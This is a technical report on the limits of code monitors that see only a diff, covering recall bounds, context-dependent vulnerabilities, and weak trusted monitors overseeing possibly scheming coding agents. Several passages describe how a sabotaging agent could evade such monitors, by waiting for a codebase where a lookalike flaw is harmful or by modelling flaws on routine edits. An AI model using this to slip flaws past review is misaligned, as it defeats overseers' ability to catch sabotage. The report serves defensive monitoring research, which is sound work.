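# Vulnerabilities that code monitors miss when they see only the change

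## What a code monitor is shown and how it is scored

A code monitor is a program, now usually a language model, that reads a proposed change to software and judges whether it looks harmful. The change often comes from a coding agent, a language model that a developer has asked to fix a bug or add a feature. The agent opens files, edits them and runs commands largely on its own. Agents produce code faster than people can read it, so companies use monitors to check changes before they go into the finished product. A monitor may catch honest mistakes, and also sabotage if an agent ever inserts a flaw on purpose. This report covers vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone read, alter or break things they should have no access to.

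A repository stores a software project's source files, configuration, tests and history. When someone proposes a change, a tool computes the diff, which lists the lines the change adds and removes. Many monitors read little else. According to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), most earlier attempts at automated review gave the model only the diff, sometimes with a little surrounding code. This is the fastest way to review, but it often leaves out how the change interacts with the rest of the codebase. A monitor that works this way, with at most a task description added, is called a diff-level monitor.

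### One change, from edit to running system

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to add a "download invoice" button. The agent adds eight lines to one file. One of them calls `get_invoice(number)`, an existing function elsewhere in the repository, and sends the result to the customer's browser.

While working, the agent probably opened the file that defines `get_invoice`, looked at how other pages use it and ran some tests. The diff includes none of this. The diff tool finds the longest sequence of lines that the old and new text share, then prints the remaining lines, marking removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign. It usually also prints three unchanged lines on either side of a change so that the reader can find the place. A reviewer who has only the diff sees the call to `get_invoice` but not the function itself, and has to guess whether the function checks that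 the invoice belongs to the customer who asked for it.

A diff also doesn't show lines that the agent should have written but didn't. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had weaker models review changes that GPT-5.4 had made to real Python projects. When shown only the diff, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, accepted all nine changes in the development set that left out required behaviour. These omissions were unfinished work rather than security holes, but a diff doesn't show a missing security check either.

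The agent next saves its work on a branch, a separate line of development, and opens a pull request, which submits the proposed change for review before anyone merges it into the repository. On the code-hosting site GitHub, the diff is one of several tabs in a pull request. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists other tabs for the description and reviewers' comments, the history of the branch, and the results of automated tests and builds. A monitor that receives only the diff misses all of this, including any statement of what the change was for.

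The diff can also omit recent changes to the main line. According to GitHub's *Branches*, a pull request's diff compares the branch with the last version it shared with the main line, which may differ from the current one. If a colleague rewrote `get_invoice` on the main line yesterday, the invoice diff does not change. GitHub prepares a simulated merge where it can, according to GitHub's *Pull requests*, and automated tools can examine that instead, but a monitor that gets only the diff never sees the merged result.

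The usual justification for reviewing changes one at a time before merging them is an argument by induction. Kellogg's lecture slides, *Code Review*, state it as follows: if version *n* is good, and the diff between version *n* and version *n* + 1 is good, then version *n* + 1 is good. For this to hold, a "good" diff must be fine when added to version *n*, not just look fine by itself, and judging that requires knowing version *n*. Accordingly, Kellogg defines modern code review as review typically done by a developer who already knows the code in question. A diff-level monitor lacks that familiarity, so the induction gives it much less support.

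After the merge, the code still has to be turned into a running program. *V. Build, release, run*, from the Twelve-Factor App's published rules for web applications, splits this into three stages. The build stage fetches the project's dependencies (code written by other people) and compiles everything into one bundle. The diff contains at most a name and version number for each dependency. The release stage combines the bundle with the configuration for a particular installation. If the shop turns its login requirement on and off through a setting, the invoice diff doesn't show whether the requirement is on. The run stage starts the program, and live data and neighbouring services come in only once it is running.

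### Five levels of input

The context of a change is everything outside the diff that is relevant to whether the change is safe. Whoever sets up a monitor can show it some of this context along with the diff, and monitors differ a good deal in how much they get.

| Input | What the monitor receives | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Diff only | Changed lines, a few neighbouring lines, perhaps the task description | The call to `get_invoice` |
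| Diff plus whole files | The full text of every file that the change touches | The rest of the invoice page, but not `get_invoice`, which lives in another file |
| Diff plus selected related code | Passages that some other program picked out beforehand | `get_invoice`, if the selection happened to include it |
| Free search of the repository | Tools to open and search any file | `get_invoice` and every place that uses it, if the monitor looks |
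| Search plus running the code | The same tools, and a place to execute the program | A test in which one customer requests another's invoice |

A code monitor can be given selected code along with the change, or it can search for code itself. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tried both approaches. In its selection set-ups, a text-matching method supplied three pieces of code that resembled the change. In its search set-up, an agent decided what to open and how much. Text matching can miss relevant code because the function that makes a change dangerous may share hardly any words with it. An agent that searches can follow the actual call, though it can also stop too early.

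Labels in the research literature don't correspond exactly to these levels, so it helps to check what the model actually received. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) compares three inputs and likens them to GitHub's email notification, its web page, and a full code editor with the repository open. The fullest input is a fixed text of about 2,500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 2,000 for the smallest, and the model cannot look anything up. In this report's terms, that input is selected related code, not free search.

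Zhang and colleagues had experienced engineers mark, for each of 1,505 review comments, how much code a reviewer would need to see to write it. The diff was enough for 754 comments, about half. Another 518 needed the whole file, and 233 needed the wider repository. The comments cover all kinds of issues, not just security, and about three quarters of them were generated by language models and then checked by engineers. The set therefore probably underrepresents problems that models tend to miss, which may well be the ones that need more context. For vulnerabilities, the 15% that needed the repository is thus better treated as a rough lower bound than as an estimate.

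Human reviewers can usually see more than the diff. *Critique* (Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs) describes the review tool that Google's engineers use, which lets a reviewer go from a name in the diff to the code it refers to, or open the current codebase in a search tool. The nearest equivalent for a machine is letting it search the codebase freely. Even a monitor that can both search and run the code lacks some information. In a talk on the same work at OpenAI, Trębacz (2025) pointed out that a reviewer with the full repository still doesn't know the developer's intentions and often lacks the full environment, so it has to make some calculated guesses.

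### Why the monitor may be the weaker model

A trusted monitor is a model judged unlikely to sabotage its overseers, used to check the work of a more capable model that may not be trustworthy. Using a company's best model to check another copy of itself for deliberate sabotage is doubtful because, as Alignment Forum's *Untrusted monitoring* notes, if one copy is scheming then so is the other.

That judgement is usually based on the model being weak. The essay *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests giving a model a multiple-choice quiz on strategic deception and on its own situation, such as how much of its code a person will read before running it. If the model does badly even after training on similar questions, it very likely can't carry out a deception that depends on that kind of reasoning, whatever its inclinations.

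Trust is a better reason to use a weaker model as a monitor than the argument that weaker models are cheaper and faster. A LessWrong post, *Untrusted monitoring is default trusted monitoring is not*, objects that newer and stronger models sometimes cost less to run than older ones, and gives Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4 as an example.

A weaker monitor has less skill than the model that wrote the code, and the hope is that checking takes less skill than writing. Trębacz and colleagues argue that producing a correct change often requires a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong may need only one good suspicion and a targeted check. In their tests, a reviewer found a large share of known serious problems using a small fraction of the computation used for writing. But the reviewer and the writer were the same underlying model, so the result shows that reviewing can take less effort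 than writing and doesn't settle what a weaker model can do.

Guo and colleagues evaluated monitors on 122 changes by GPT-5.4 that they had held back for the final test. When Llama-3.1-8B also received the results of the projects' official tests, it caught 98% of the defective changes and wrongly rejected none of the good ones. With well-organised but unverified notes, it caught 70% and wrongly rejected 75% of the good ones. Larger models were not reliably better, as one with 235 billion parameters caught only 28% with the same sort of notes. The 98% is a ceiling, because official tests of this kind don't exist for a change that someone has just written. Still, it suggests that weak monitors perform badly partly because of the information they are given.

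### Recall, false alarms and the threshold

A monitor typically gives each change a suspicion score, such as a number from 0 to 100, and flags any change that scores at or above a threshold set by its operator. Its performance is measured by recall, the share of harmful changes it flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless changes it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduce them, so neither means much without the other. A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall but also a false-positive rate of 100%. GPT-4.1 came close to this on Guo and colleagues' development set when working from the unverified notes, catching 91% of the defective changes but also rejecting 86% of the acceptable ones.

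Suppose a monitor with 80% recall and a 2% false-positive rate reviews 1,000 changes, 10 of which are harmful. It flags 8 of the harmful changes and misses 2. It also flags 2% of the 990 harmless changes, or about 20. Someone then has to investigate about 28 alarms, of which about 20 are false alarms.

Even a 2% false alarm rate can produce many false alarms, because harmless changes are so numerous. Checking an alarm can also be slow. Trębacz recalls dismissing an automated comment on her own code, then finding after an hour of digging that it was right. At an hour each, the 20 false alarms would take half a working week. OpenAI's deployed reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day by October 2025, and at that volume a 2% rate (an illustration, not its measured rate) would mean some 2,000 false alarms a day.

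Research on code review often reports precision instead, the share of alarms that are correct. In the example it is 8 out of 28, or 29%. Precision depends on how common harmful changes are. If only 1 change in 1,000 were harmful, the same monitor at the same threshold would still raise about 20 false alarms, and its precision would drop to roughly 4%. Precision measured on a test set that is half flawed code is therefore a poor guide to precision in a workplace where nearly every change is harmless.

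Where should the threshold go? Trębacz and colleagues weigh a finding by its expected value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Raising the alarm is worthwhile when its expected benefit is above zero. Let *p* be the probability that the finding is correct, *S* the loss avoided if it is, *V* the work of checking it, and *F* the loss from a false alarm. The condition is then *p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*). Suppose checking takes one hour and a false alarm wastes another. For a minor bug that would waste five hours, the reviewer should raise the alarm only when it is more than 33% sure. For a vulnerability that would waste 200 hours, 1% is enough. This is why a tool built to please developers and a monitor built to stop sabotage can reasonably use quite different thresholds, and why a fair comparison between two monitors holds the false-positive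 rate fixed and compares recall.

Recall is hard to measure because someone must already know which changes are harmful. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that their test set contained only problems that people had already identified, so a flaw that everyone missed could not count against the reviewer. It is much easier to be sure of the right answer for small, closed problems.

### Puzzles and repositories

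Published tests of such monitors have often used self-contained programming puzzles, whose specification and complete solution fit in one short text. A typical puzzle asks for a function that takes a list of numbers and returns the length of the longest increasing run. The solution might be 20 lines long. No other code calls it and no setting changes what it does, so a monitor gains nothing from being able to search beyond the text it is shown.

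A working repository can hold thousands of files, and even the changes are larger than many whole puzzles. The median pull request in Kumar's collection, which favours projects with active human review, touches 6 files and adds 158 lines. How far puzzle scores carry over to code like this is a separate question. The answer depends on how much of the harm in a real change depends on files that the diff leaves out.

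## When a change is harmful only because of code outside it

Suppose two online shops each receive the invoice diff. In the first shop's repository, `get_invoice` checks who is logged in and refuses to return anyone else's invoice. In the second shop's, it returns whatever invoice matches the number. The eight new lines, the neighbouring lines and the task description are the same in both. Merging the diff is fine in the first shop, but in the second it lets any customer read every other customer's invoices by changing the invoice number.

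A change that is harmful only because of code outside it is called context-dependent. Let *v*(*C*, *d*) be everything a monitor receives when someone proposes change *d* to codebase *C*. Then *d* is context-dependent relative to *v* if there are two codebases, *C*₁ and *C*₂, for which *v*(*C*₁, *d*) = *v*(*C*₂, *d*), but merging *d* is harmful in *C*₁ and harmless in *C*₂. "Codebase" here includes settings, dependencies and build steps, since any of them can determine whether *d* is harmful.

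No reviewer that works only from *v* can be right about both shops, because it gets the same input for each and so gives the same verdict. If it flags the diff, it raises a false alarm at the first shop, and if it passes the diff, it misses a vulnerability at the second. Randomising the verdict doesn't help, because the reviewer would still flag the harmless version with the same probability as the harmful one.

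This argument holds however capable the reviewer is. A smarter reviewer can better guess which kind of shop is more common, and if 99 shops in 100 have a safe `get_invoice`, passing the diff is right for all but one of them. But an agent that wants to do damage can wait for a shop where `get_invoice` is unsafe.

Whether a change is context-dependent is relative to *v*. If the monitor also receives the text of `get_invoice`, the two shops' inputs differ, and the change is no longer context-dependent for that monitor. Adding to the input can reduce the number of cases with identical inputs and never increases it, though the reviewer still has to notice the difference. The argument also assumes that the reviewer knows nothing else about the codebase. A model trained on an open-source project's code may have learned what a function does, but it usually has no such knowledge of a company's private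 code.

Taken literally, the definition covers nearly every change, because someone can always contrive a codebase in which an otherwise harmless line does harm. In practice, it matters how often the same change occurs both in codebases where it is harmful and in codebases where it is harmless.

### The ceiling on recall

Let *q* be the share of harmful changes whose input is identical to that of some harmless change, *t* the monitor's recall on the remaining harmful changes, and *f* its overall false-positive rate. The monitor can't tell the lookalikes from their harmless twins, so it flags both equally often. If it flags the twins no more often than it flags harmless changes in general, then

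recall ≤ (1 − *q*)*t* + *qf*

Suppose *q* is 0.4 (an illustrative value, not a measured one), *t* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.02. The first term is 0.54 and the second is 0.008, so recall is at most about 0.55. Out of 100 harmful changes, the monitor catches 54 of the 60 it could in principle recognise and fewer than one of the 40 lookalikes. About 6 of the 45 misses come from a lack of skill and 39 from a lack of information. Even a flawless reader, with *t* equal to 1, would reach only 61%. Showing the monitor enough extra code to halve *q*, with no improvement in skill, would raise the limit to 72%.

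The assumption about the twins can fail, for example if they cluster in sensitive places such as login and payment code, where a monitor flags more changes than usual. Let *s* be the share of harmless changes that are twins. Even if all of a monitor's false alarms are on twins, it can flag at most *f*/*s* of them. With *s* at 5% and *f* at 2%, that is 40%. If the harmful lookalikes are spread over the same inputs in the same proportions, the limit rises to 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.70. But this monitor could not raise a false alarm on any other harmless change, so keeping *t* at 0.9 would be hard. An agent that models its flaws on the most routine edits would have the opposite effect, since a monitor probably flags those edits less often than average.

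### Flaws that a better reader could find

Some flaws are hard to spot even when the input contains everything needed to find them. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) describes a login function from a project called PolarLearn. The function returns the same error whether the email address or the password is wrong, which is standard practice because it keeps outsiders from learning which accounts exist. But it hashes the password (converts it to a scrambled form, which takes time) only when the account exists. A failed login therefore takes longer for a real account, so an attacker can learn which accounts exist by timing the responses.

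The function is 13 lines long, and anyone who knows that hashing is slow can see the mistake in those lines. Liu and Böhme tried five methods built on the same language model, and only their own found it. Their method asks the model what the developer was assuming and when each assumption would fail. In terms of the bound, the better method raised *t* without changing *q*.

Weak reviewers can also treat two different inputs as identical. Researchers often test models on pairs of functions, one vulnerable and the other its repaired version. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) reports that every model tested on one such collection, up to GPT-4.1-mini, scored between 49% and 54%. Earlier work by Zibaeirad and Vieira traced similarly low scores to models giving the same answer for both functions. Some of those repairs may make sense only with more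 context, but where the text is enough to show which version is vulnerable, a stronger model could do better.

Skill can also solve the problem of disguised code. A misleading name or a needlessly tangled expression may fool a hurried reader, but the harm is in the lines shown, so a patient reader can find it, and so can a program that simplifies the code first.

### Manifest and latent bugs

Static analysis, which looks for bugs in code without running it, distinguishes manifest bugs from latent ones, a distinction similar to context dependence but not quite the same. *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* (Le, Raad and colleagues, 2022) presents Pulse-X, an analyser that examines functions one at a time and so needs a rule for which suspected bugs to report. In the paper, a bug is manifest if the function can go wrong whatever state the program is in when it is called,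 and latent if it appears only when the inputs meet some condition. The paper's example of a latent bug is `deref(x)`, which writes a number to the memory address `x` and crashes if `x` is null, meaning that it points nowhere. Most callers never pass null, so the function is usually harmless.

Formally, an error *E* in code *K* is manifest if, from every starting state *σ*, *K* can reach an error state *σ*′ that fits the description *E*. *Outcome Logic* (2023) points out that this definition uses no precondition. Showing that an error is manifest amounts to showing that the code can reach it from the condition "true", which every state satisfies.

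The definition concerns the program's state at the time of the call, whereas context dependence concerns what the reviewer has been able to read. A case from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, shows the difference. The function `ssl_excert_prepend` calls `app_malloc` to allocate memory, then writes to that memory without checking that the allocation succeeded. Pulse-X reported this as a manifest bug. An OpenSSL maintainer replied that it was a false alarm, because `app_malloc` stops the whole program if it can't allocate the memory.

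The repository turned out to contain two functions called `app_malloc`. The one the maintainer had in mind stopped the program, but Pulse-X had traced the call to the other one, which was in code that supports the tests and returned null. The maintainer then accepted the report and made the second `app_malloc` stop the program too. This fixed the bug in `ssl_excert_prepend` without changing that function's code, so a bug can be manifest and still be impossible to confirm from the function alone.

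A reviewer may not need outside context to identify a latent bug if the diff also shows the caller. In a talk on the same work, Le (2022) gives the example of `chopup_args`, an OpenSSL function with an error that occurs only if a certain counter is zero when the function starts. The program's `main` function sets the counter to zero and then calls `chopup_args`. A reviewer who saw only `chopup_args` would have to guess the counter's value, but a diff that contained both functions would show it.

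### Judging functions on their own

*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2025) gives the most direct evidence of how common it is for a flaw to be impossible to judge from the code alone. The study sampled 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three popular collections of C code that researchers use to train and test vulnerability detectors. The 300 functions came from 80 open-source projects. Two security researchers, both co-authors, independently reviewed all of them, which took more than 150 hours. For each function, they read the change that had repaired it and any public vulnerability report, then decided whether the function was really the source of a security flaw.

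They agreed on 82% of the functions and settled the rest by discussion. Only 151 of the 300 were truly vulnerable. Most of the others had merely been edited in the same repair, for instance to pass an extra argument, or came from changes that weren't security repairs. The researchers then found that a reader couldn't identify any of the 151 flaws from the function's own code.

Risse and colleagues sorted the 151 by what the reader was missing. Adding up the three collections gives these totals:

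| What the verdict depends on | Functions | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another function that this one calls | 73 | 48% | A Wi-Fi driver copies as many bytes as a record says it holds, and a different function supplies the record |
| The arguments that callers pass in | 64 | 42% | A machine-learning library divides by `num_splits` and crashes if a caller passes zero |
| Global variables and macros | 9 | 6% | A build setting decides whether an image library reserves a fixed amount of memory, which may be too little |
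| Type declarations | 3 | 2% | Code multiplies a count of menu items by the size of one item, and the result may be too large to store |
| The machine the program runs on | 2 | 1% | A file may or may not exist in some directory |

The researchers also took 90 functions labelled secure and tried to think of a reasonable setting in which each would be vulnerable, and they succeeded for 82. This is weaker evidence than the first result, because many C functions crash if a caller passes them a null pointer. But it shows how many harmless functions could look suspicious to a reviewer who can't see the callers.

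Zhang and Chen (2026), in *VulValidate*, independently checked the first round of labels by having an AI agent rebuild old versions of the programs and attack them. On the two collections that both studies covered, the agent agreed with the human labels on 77% and 78% of the functions where it reached a decision. An earlier team of human labellers had agreed with Risse and colleagues on 77% of the functions that both teams labelled. In one collection, 17 of the agent's 21 disagreements were over functions that the humans had called secure and the agent confirmed as faulty. So the figure of 151 could easily be off by a few dozen. The agent did not test the more striking claim that every one of the flaws needed outside context.

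Zhang and Chen also found that 10.5% of the distinct functions labelled vulnerable appear elsewhere with a non-vulnerable label. Most of these conflicts are between collections that used different labelling rules, so many are probably labelling errors rather than cases where the same text is harmful in one place and harmless in another.

### From functions to diffs

If *q* were 1, the bound would limit recall to at most the false-positive rate, and a diff-level monitor would be useless. There are good reasons not to conclude from the 151 out of 151 that *q* is 1.

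The study looked at functions rather than diffs. A diff can contain less than a function, such as three lines from the middle of a long one. It can also contain more, such as changes to both a function and its caller, or code that someone removed. If a diff shows a deleted length check, that looks bad whoever calls the function, but the finished function alone wouldn't show that the check had ever existed. Risse and colleagues see no reason why the problem wouldn't also affect lines or commits (saved sets of changes), but they left that question to later work. Their sample may also lean towards difficult cases, because every flaw in it reached released or shared code before anyone fixed it.

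The standard was also strict, because a flaw counted as context-dependent if the reader needed any fact from outside the function. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) mentions a collection of 97 zero-day flaws, which had no fix available when they came to light. In 21 of them, or 22%, the fault appears in one function and the repair belongs in another. Putting 0.22 into the bound, with *t* and *f* as before, gives a recall of at most 71%. But 22% probably understates the share of context-dependent flaws, because a flaw can appear in the same function as its repair and still depend on the code that calls that function.

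The labelling rule is also open to criticism because, when a check in either the called function or its caller would have fixed a flaw, the researchers blamed only the called function. This must have increased the number of cases that depend on arguments. But if they had blamed the caller, those cases would still have depended on code outside the function, because someone reading only the caller would see it pass along an unchecked value without knowing whether the called function checks it. The rule therefore probably affected the 48% and 42% in the table more than the total.

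It is also inconsistent to blame a function for a missing check and then say that nobody can spot the problem by reading that function. If the function is supposed to do the check, a reader can see that it's missing. Liu and Böhme, one of whom also worked on the earlier study, seem to accept part of this point. One of their cases is a function that cancels a payment after checking that the payment belongs to the right website, but not that it belongs to the person asking. They classify the flaw as independent of context because the developer's assumption is unsound wherever it appears. But a caller could have checked the owner beforehand, just as `get_invoice` might in the safe shop, so whether such a flaw counts as local depends on which code is supposed to do the check.

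### Requiring every function to check its inputs

The most practical objection is that a reviewer could insist that every function check its own inputs, and flag any function that doesn't. The reviewer would then need to know only whether the code follows the rule, not whether a flaw is real. Many of the 64 argument cases would become visible. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the Linux kernel that the rule would also catch. A short function in a USB driver releases a lock without checking whether its argument is null, and some error-handling code elsewhere calls it with null.

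Judging functions without their callers leads to false alarms. On an old version of OpenSSL, Pulse-X found 306 possible errors and reported only 26, of which developers have since fixed 19. Le and colleagues looked at the rest, found that many had never been fixed, and saw no reason to fix them. According to Le's talk, UC-KLEE, another tool that had to judge functions without their callers, reported 474 errors on OpenSSL, of which 11 (2.3%) were real.

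A local rule works better for some kinds of bug. Pulse-X reports latent memory leaks (memory that a program reserves and never frees) because the caller rarely causes them. Developers later fixed 7 of the 14 it reported in that old version.

Modern language models do better than these figures suggest if they state the conditions under which code would be vulnerable and leave someone else to decide whether it is. Liu and Böhme gave their method 50 functions in ten programming languages, each with a known recent flaw, without the surrounding code. It correctly explained 39 of the flaws and produced about 8 findings for each one it explained. When the researchers checked the first finding for every function by hand, 37 of the 50 were real. Ten of the 13 false findings described a danger that a caller or called function already handled, in code the model was not given.

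This result is consistent with the bound, which limits recall at a given false-positive rate. A monitor can catch many harmful changes that look like harmless ones if it is also allowed to flag the harmless ones. Every function in that test contained a known flaw, so the 37 real findings out of 50 are weak evidence of precision on everyday changes.

A company could go further and make input checks a rule for its programmers as well as its reviewers. Harmless code without checks would then become rare, so reviewers would see fewer harmless changes that look identical to vulnerable ones. Adding the checks to an existing codebase would be a lot of work, and some functions lack the information they need to do them. For example, `get_invoice(number)` receives an invoice number but not the identity of the person requesting it. Unless the function can get that identity another way, other code has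 to do the check.

### A line with no check missing

A flaw in the MariaDB database server is harder for any local rule. Before MariaDB runs a query, a component called the optimiser rearranges it to run faster, and for this it needs to know which expressions are constants. One class of object, `Item_direct_view_ref`, stands in for an expression inside a view, which is a saved query that people can use like a table. Its method `const_item()` tells the optimiser whether the expression is constant. Until 2021 the method consisted of a single statement:

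`return used_tables() == 0;`

An expression that refers to no table columns is usually constant, but one like `SUM(1)` is not. It adds 1 for every row in a group, so its value depends on how many rows the group has. *MDEV-25635 Assertion failure when pushing from HAVING into WHERE of view* (Babaev, 2021) repaired a method that could lead the optimiser to treat such an expression as constant. The fix added a test with a table containing 3, 7, 1, 3, 7, 7 and 3, where `SUM(1)` is 1 for the group of ones and 3 for the threes and the sevens. The new version of the method checks whether the underlying expression is constant and adds a condition about missing values.

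How much harm the old line did depended on the version of MariaDB it was in. According to Babaev, it could produce wrong query results in version 10.2. By version 10.4, developers had changed the optimiser so that it could move conditions from a query's HAVING clause, which filters groups, to its WHERE clause, which filters rows before grouping. The same line could then crash the server. Ubuntu's *CVE-2021-46666* (2022) lists the crash as a medium-severity vulnerability, scoring 5.5 out of 10. The wrong results in version 10.2 were also harmful, but the listing describes the crash.

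A rule about checking inputs doesn't apply here, because the method takes no arguments and no check is missing. Li and colleagues, who use the case to motivate their own detection system, list what a reader would need to know, including how the optimiser calls `const_item()` when it moves conditions, what the stand-in object represents, and the optimiser state that affects how it handles constants. The before-and-after lines they print don't match Babaev's actual change, but their diagnosis agrees with his.

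Jiang reported the flaw in *Assertion failure when pushing from HAVING into WHERE of view* after using a fuzzing tool, which feeds a running program large numbers of generated inputs until one causes a failure. Nobody seems to have found the flaw by reading the line. A monitor that received Babaev's repair could easily identify the problem, since the diff includes a test that demonstrates it. But when the original line was first written, a monitor would have seen only one short, sensible-looking statement.

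## Flaws that run through several source files

The MariaDB statement caused harm because of how the optimiser, elsewhere in the code, used its result. Similar flaws arise when untrusted data passes through a program along a path that doesn't check it, when a function no longer provides a guarantee that its callers rely on, or when one entry point lacks a check that the others have. The information that reveals the flaw is in a different place in each case, so a reviewer has to search differently for each.

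### Untrusted data on an unguarded route

Many attacks begin with text that an outsider controls, such as a search term or an address. The place where this text enters the program is called a source, and an operation where it can do damage is called a sink. *Practical Type-Based Taint Checking and Inference (Extended Version)* (2025) gives two standard examples. In SQL injection, the sink is a database query. In cross-site scripting, the sink is the code that writes a web page, where an attacker's text can run as a script in someone else's browser. A sanitiser is code between the source and the sink that checks or cleans the text.

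The data is safe only if every route to the sink passes through a suitable sanitiser. Suppose the online shop lets customers leave a delivery note. The code behind the web form removes any scripts and saves the note, and a warehouse page in another file prints it exactly as saved. An agent then adds ordering by phone app, and its new code saves the note without removing scripts. The diff shows text being saved to a database, as many harmless diffs do, and the change is dangerous only because the warehouse page doesn't sanitise notes before printing them.

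In stored cross-site scripting, one file writes harmful text to a database and another reads it, with no function call connecting the two. *TaintRadar* (2026) presents a tool that traces data through PHP web applications. Without a model of the database, the tool could find the sink but no path to it. The full version found 35 of 42 known vulnerabilities in 19 applications, and every stored cross-site scripting case it found depended on the database model.

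### A changed promise

Functions depend on each other to meet certain conditions, which programmers often leave unwritten. *Will Dependency Conflicts Affect My Program's Semantics?* (2020) uses the usual terms for these conditions. A precondition is what a caller must satisfy before calling a function, and a postcondition is what the function must satisfy before it returns. A change that weakens a postcondition can break callers whose own code hasn't changed.

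Suppose some of the shop's pages crash for visitors who haven't logged in, because the pages try to greet a customer who doesn't exist. An agent fixes this in `accounts.py`:

```diff
 def current_user(request):
     user = find_by_cookie(request)
-    return user
+    return user or Guest()
```

For an anonymous visitor, `find_by_cookie` returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing". The old `current_user` passed that on. The new one returns a `Guest` object, which has a name to greet and no privileges. Programmers often fix this kind of crash in just this way. But `prices.py`, which the diff leaves alone, contains this function:

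```python
def wholesale_prices(request):
    if current_user(request) is None:
        return error("Please log in")
    return price_list()
```

Before the change, an anonymous visitor got the error message. Now `current_user` never returns `None`, so the check never stops anyone and anyone can read the confidential price list. The change is a vulnerability because `wholesale_prices` treats any return value other than `None` as proof of a login. The same diff would be harmless in a shop where every page checks logins through a separate function.

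A careful reviewer could see from the diff that the return value has changed and ask which callers relied on `None`, but the same question arises whenever a return value changes. Answering it requires finding every use of `current_user` in the repository, and the diff doesn't list them. Each use has to be checked, because one bad caller out of forty is enough to create a vulnerability.

Code can also rely on a function's side effects, which are the things it does besides returning a value. If a page relies on a password-reset function to shut out an intruder, and that function stops ending old login sessions, the intruder can stay logged in.

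Ordinary development work can also change what a function guarantees. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) describes a chat-bot plugin for coffee-shop polls that moved to a newer version of lodash, a JavaScript library. In the old version, calling `_.sample()` with a count of 3 returned a list of three random items. The new version ignores the count and returns a single item. The plugin's call still ran, because JavaScript doesn't check the number of arguments, but the plugin ended up with an empty list of venues. Six tests failed, with error messages that pointed to the test file rather than to lodash.

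Return values change in this way most often. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a literature review, reports that they account for about 55% of 296 behavioural incompatibilities, and exceptions and crashes for another 35%. Tests may not catch these changes. *Will Dependency Conflicts Affect My Program's Semantics?* analysed 150 pairs of conflicting library methods that altered a program's behaviour. In 135 of them, variable values changed but no test result did.

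### An entry point that skips the check

An application usually has many entry points, such as web pages, app requests and administrative tools, and a rule like "customers may see only their own invoices" has to hold at all of them. *ABSENTIA* (2026) contrasts a missing rule of this kind with SQL injection, because the defect lies in the relation between a person and a resource and there is no flow of bad data to trace. An invoice number can be valid and cleaned and still belong to another customer. An analysis of such code has to work out not only whether a value came from outside but also, as *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) puts it, whose value it is.

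In November 2025, a flaw of this type in the reviewing system for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions, according to *ABSENTIA*.

Often the only evidence of a security rule is that neighbouring code follows it. If eleven administrative pages call `require_staff` and a twelfth doesn't, the twelfth is suspicious, although it may be public on purpose, as a login page must be. A reviewer who sees only the diff that adds the twelfth page can't make this comparison. Some web frameworks also apply such checks to every page automatically, so a page doesn't need to mention the check itself.

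Reading the whole application helps, but these flaws are still hard to find. *ABSENTIA* tested detectors on 30 published access-control flaws from 25 repositories. CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used rule-based analysers, found none of them. A system built on a language model found 19, and about half of its alarms were correct.

### How often repair and damage lie apart

In *On the Effectiveness of Function-Level Vulnerability Detectors for Inter-Procedural Vulnerabilities*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared where developers repair a vulnerability with where it first does damage. They collected 769 known vulnerabilities from 53 open-source C and C++ products. Their tool, VulTrigger, starts from the repair, picks out the variables involved and follows them through the program to a statement that can go wrong, such as a division or a memory copy. The tool found a correct statement for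 only 70% of the vulnerabilities, so the study's figures depend on manual checks by five researchers, with at least two examining each case.

In 24.3% of the vulnerabilities, or about 187, the repair and the damage were in different functions. The study calls these inter-procedural. The chain between the two points averaged 2.8 functions, including both ends. In one example, from code that prints network packets, the repair changes `p + 2` to `p` in one function. That function passes the address to a second function, which passes it to a third, and the third reads past the end of the data.

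The study counts functions, not files, and two functions may well be in the same file. The sample also covers only 16 types of flaw, mostly errors in memory handling and arithmetic, so it includes no cases of missing access rules. For two of the types, both memory or resource leaks, the study defines the damage as happening in the repaired function, so they could never count as inter-procedural. The 24.3% is therefore a reasonable estimate for C code with memory errors, but a poor one for web applications.

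In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead measured how often a reader needs to see other code. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the code of 138 vulnerable functions, with a summary of each confirmed defect, and asked whether the function alone was enough to reach the right verdict. The answer was no for 99 (71.7%). One of these was `pj_scan_get_char`, from the communications library PJSIP, which reads the next character of a message without checking whether the message has ended. The function looks like ordinary code, but the flaw depends on a type definition and on a caller that can move the reading position past the end of the message.

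So the share is 24%, 72% or, in the sample that Risse and colleagues labelled by hand, 100%, depending on the question. The two higher figures are more relevant to a monitor, because they reflect what a reader needs to know rather than where the repair and the damage are. The 72% comes from a language model's judgement, and a model that already has a summary of the defect may find the code more revealing than a reviewer without one would. The study also evaluates its own detector on PrimeVul, a collection that leaves out repairs to several functions at once, as Li and colleagues note in the paper that describes the MariaDB flaw. If the 138 functions came from there too, 72% is probably low for that reason as well.

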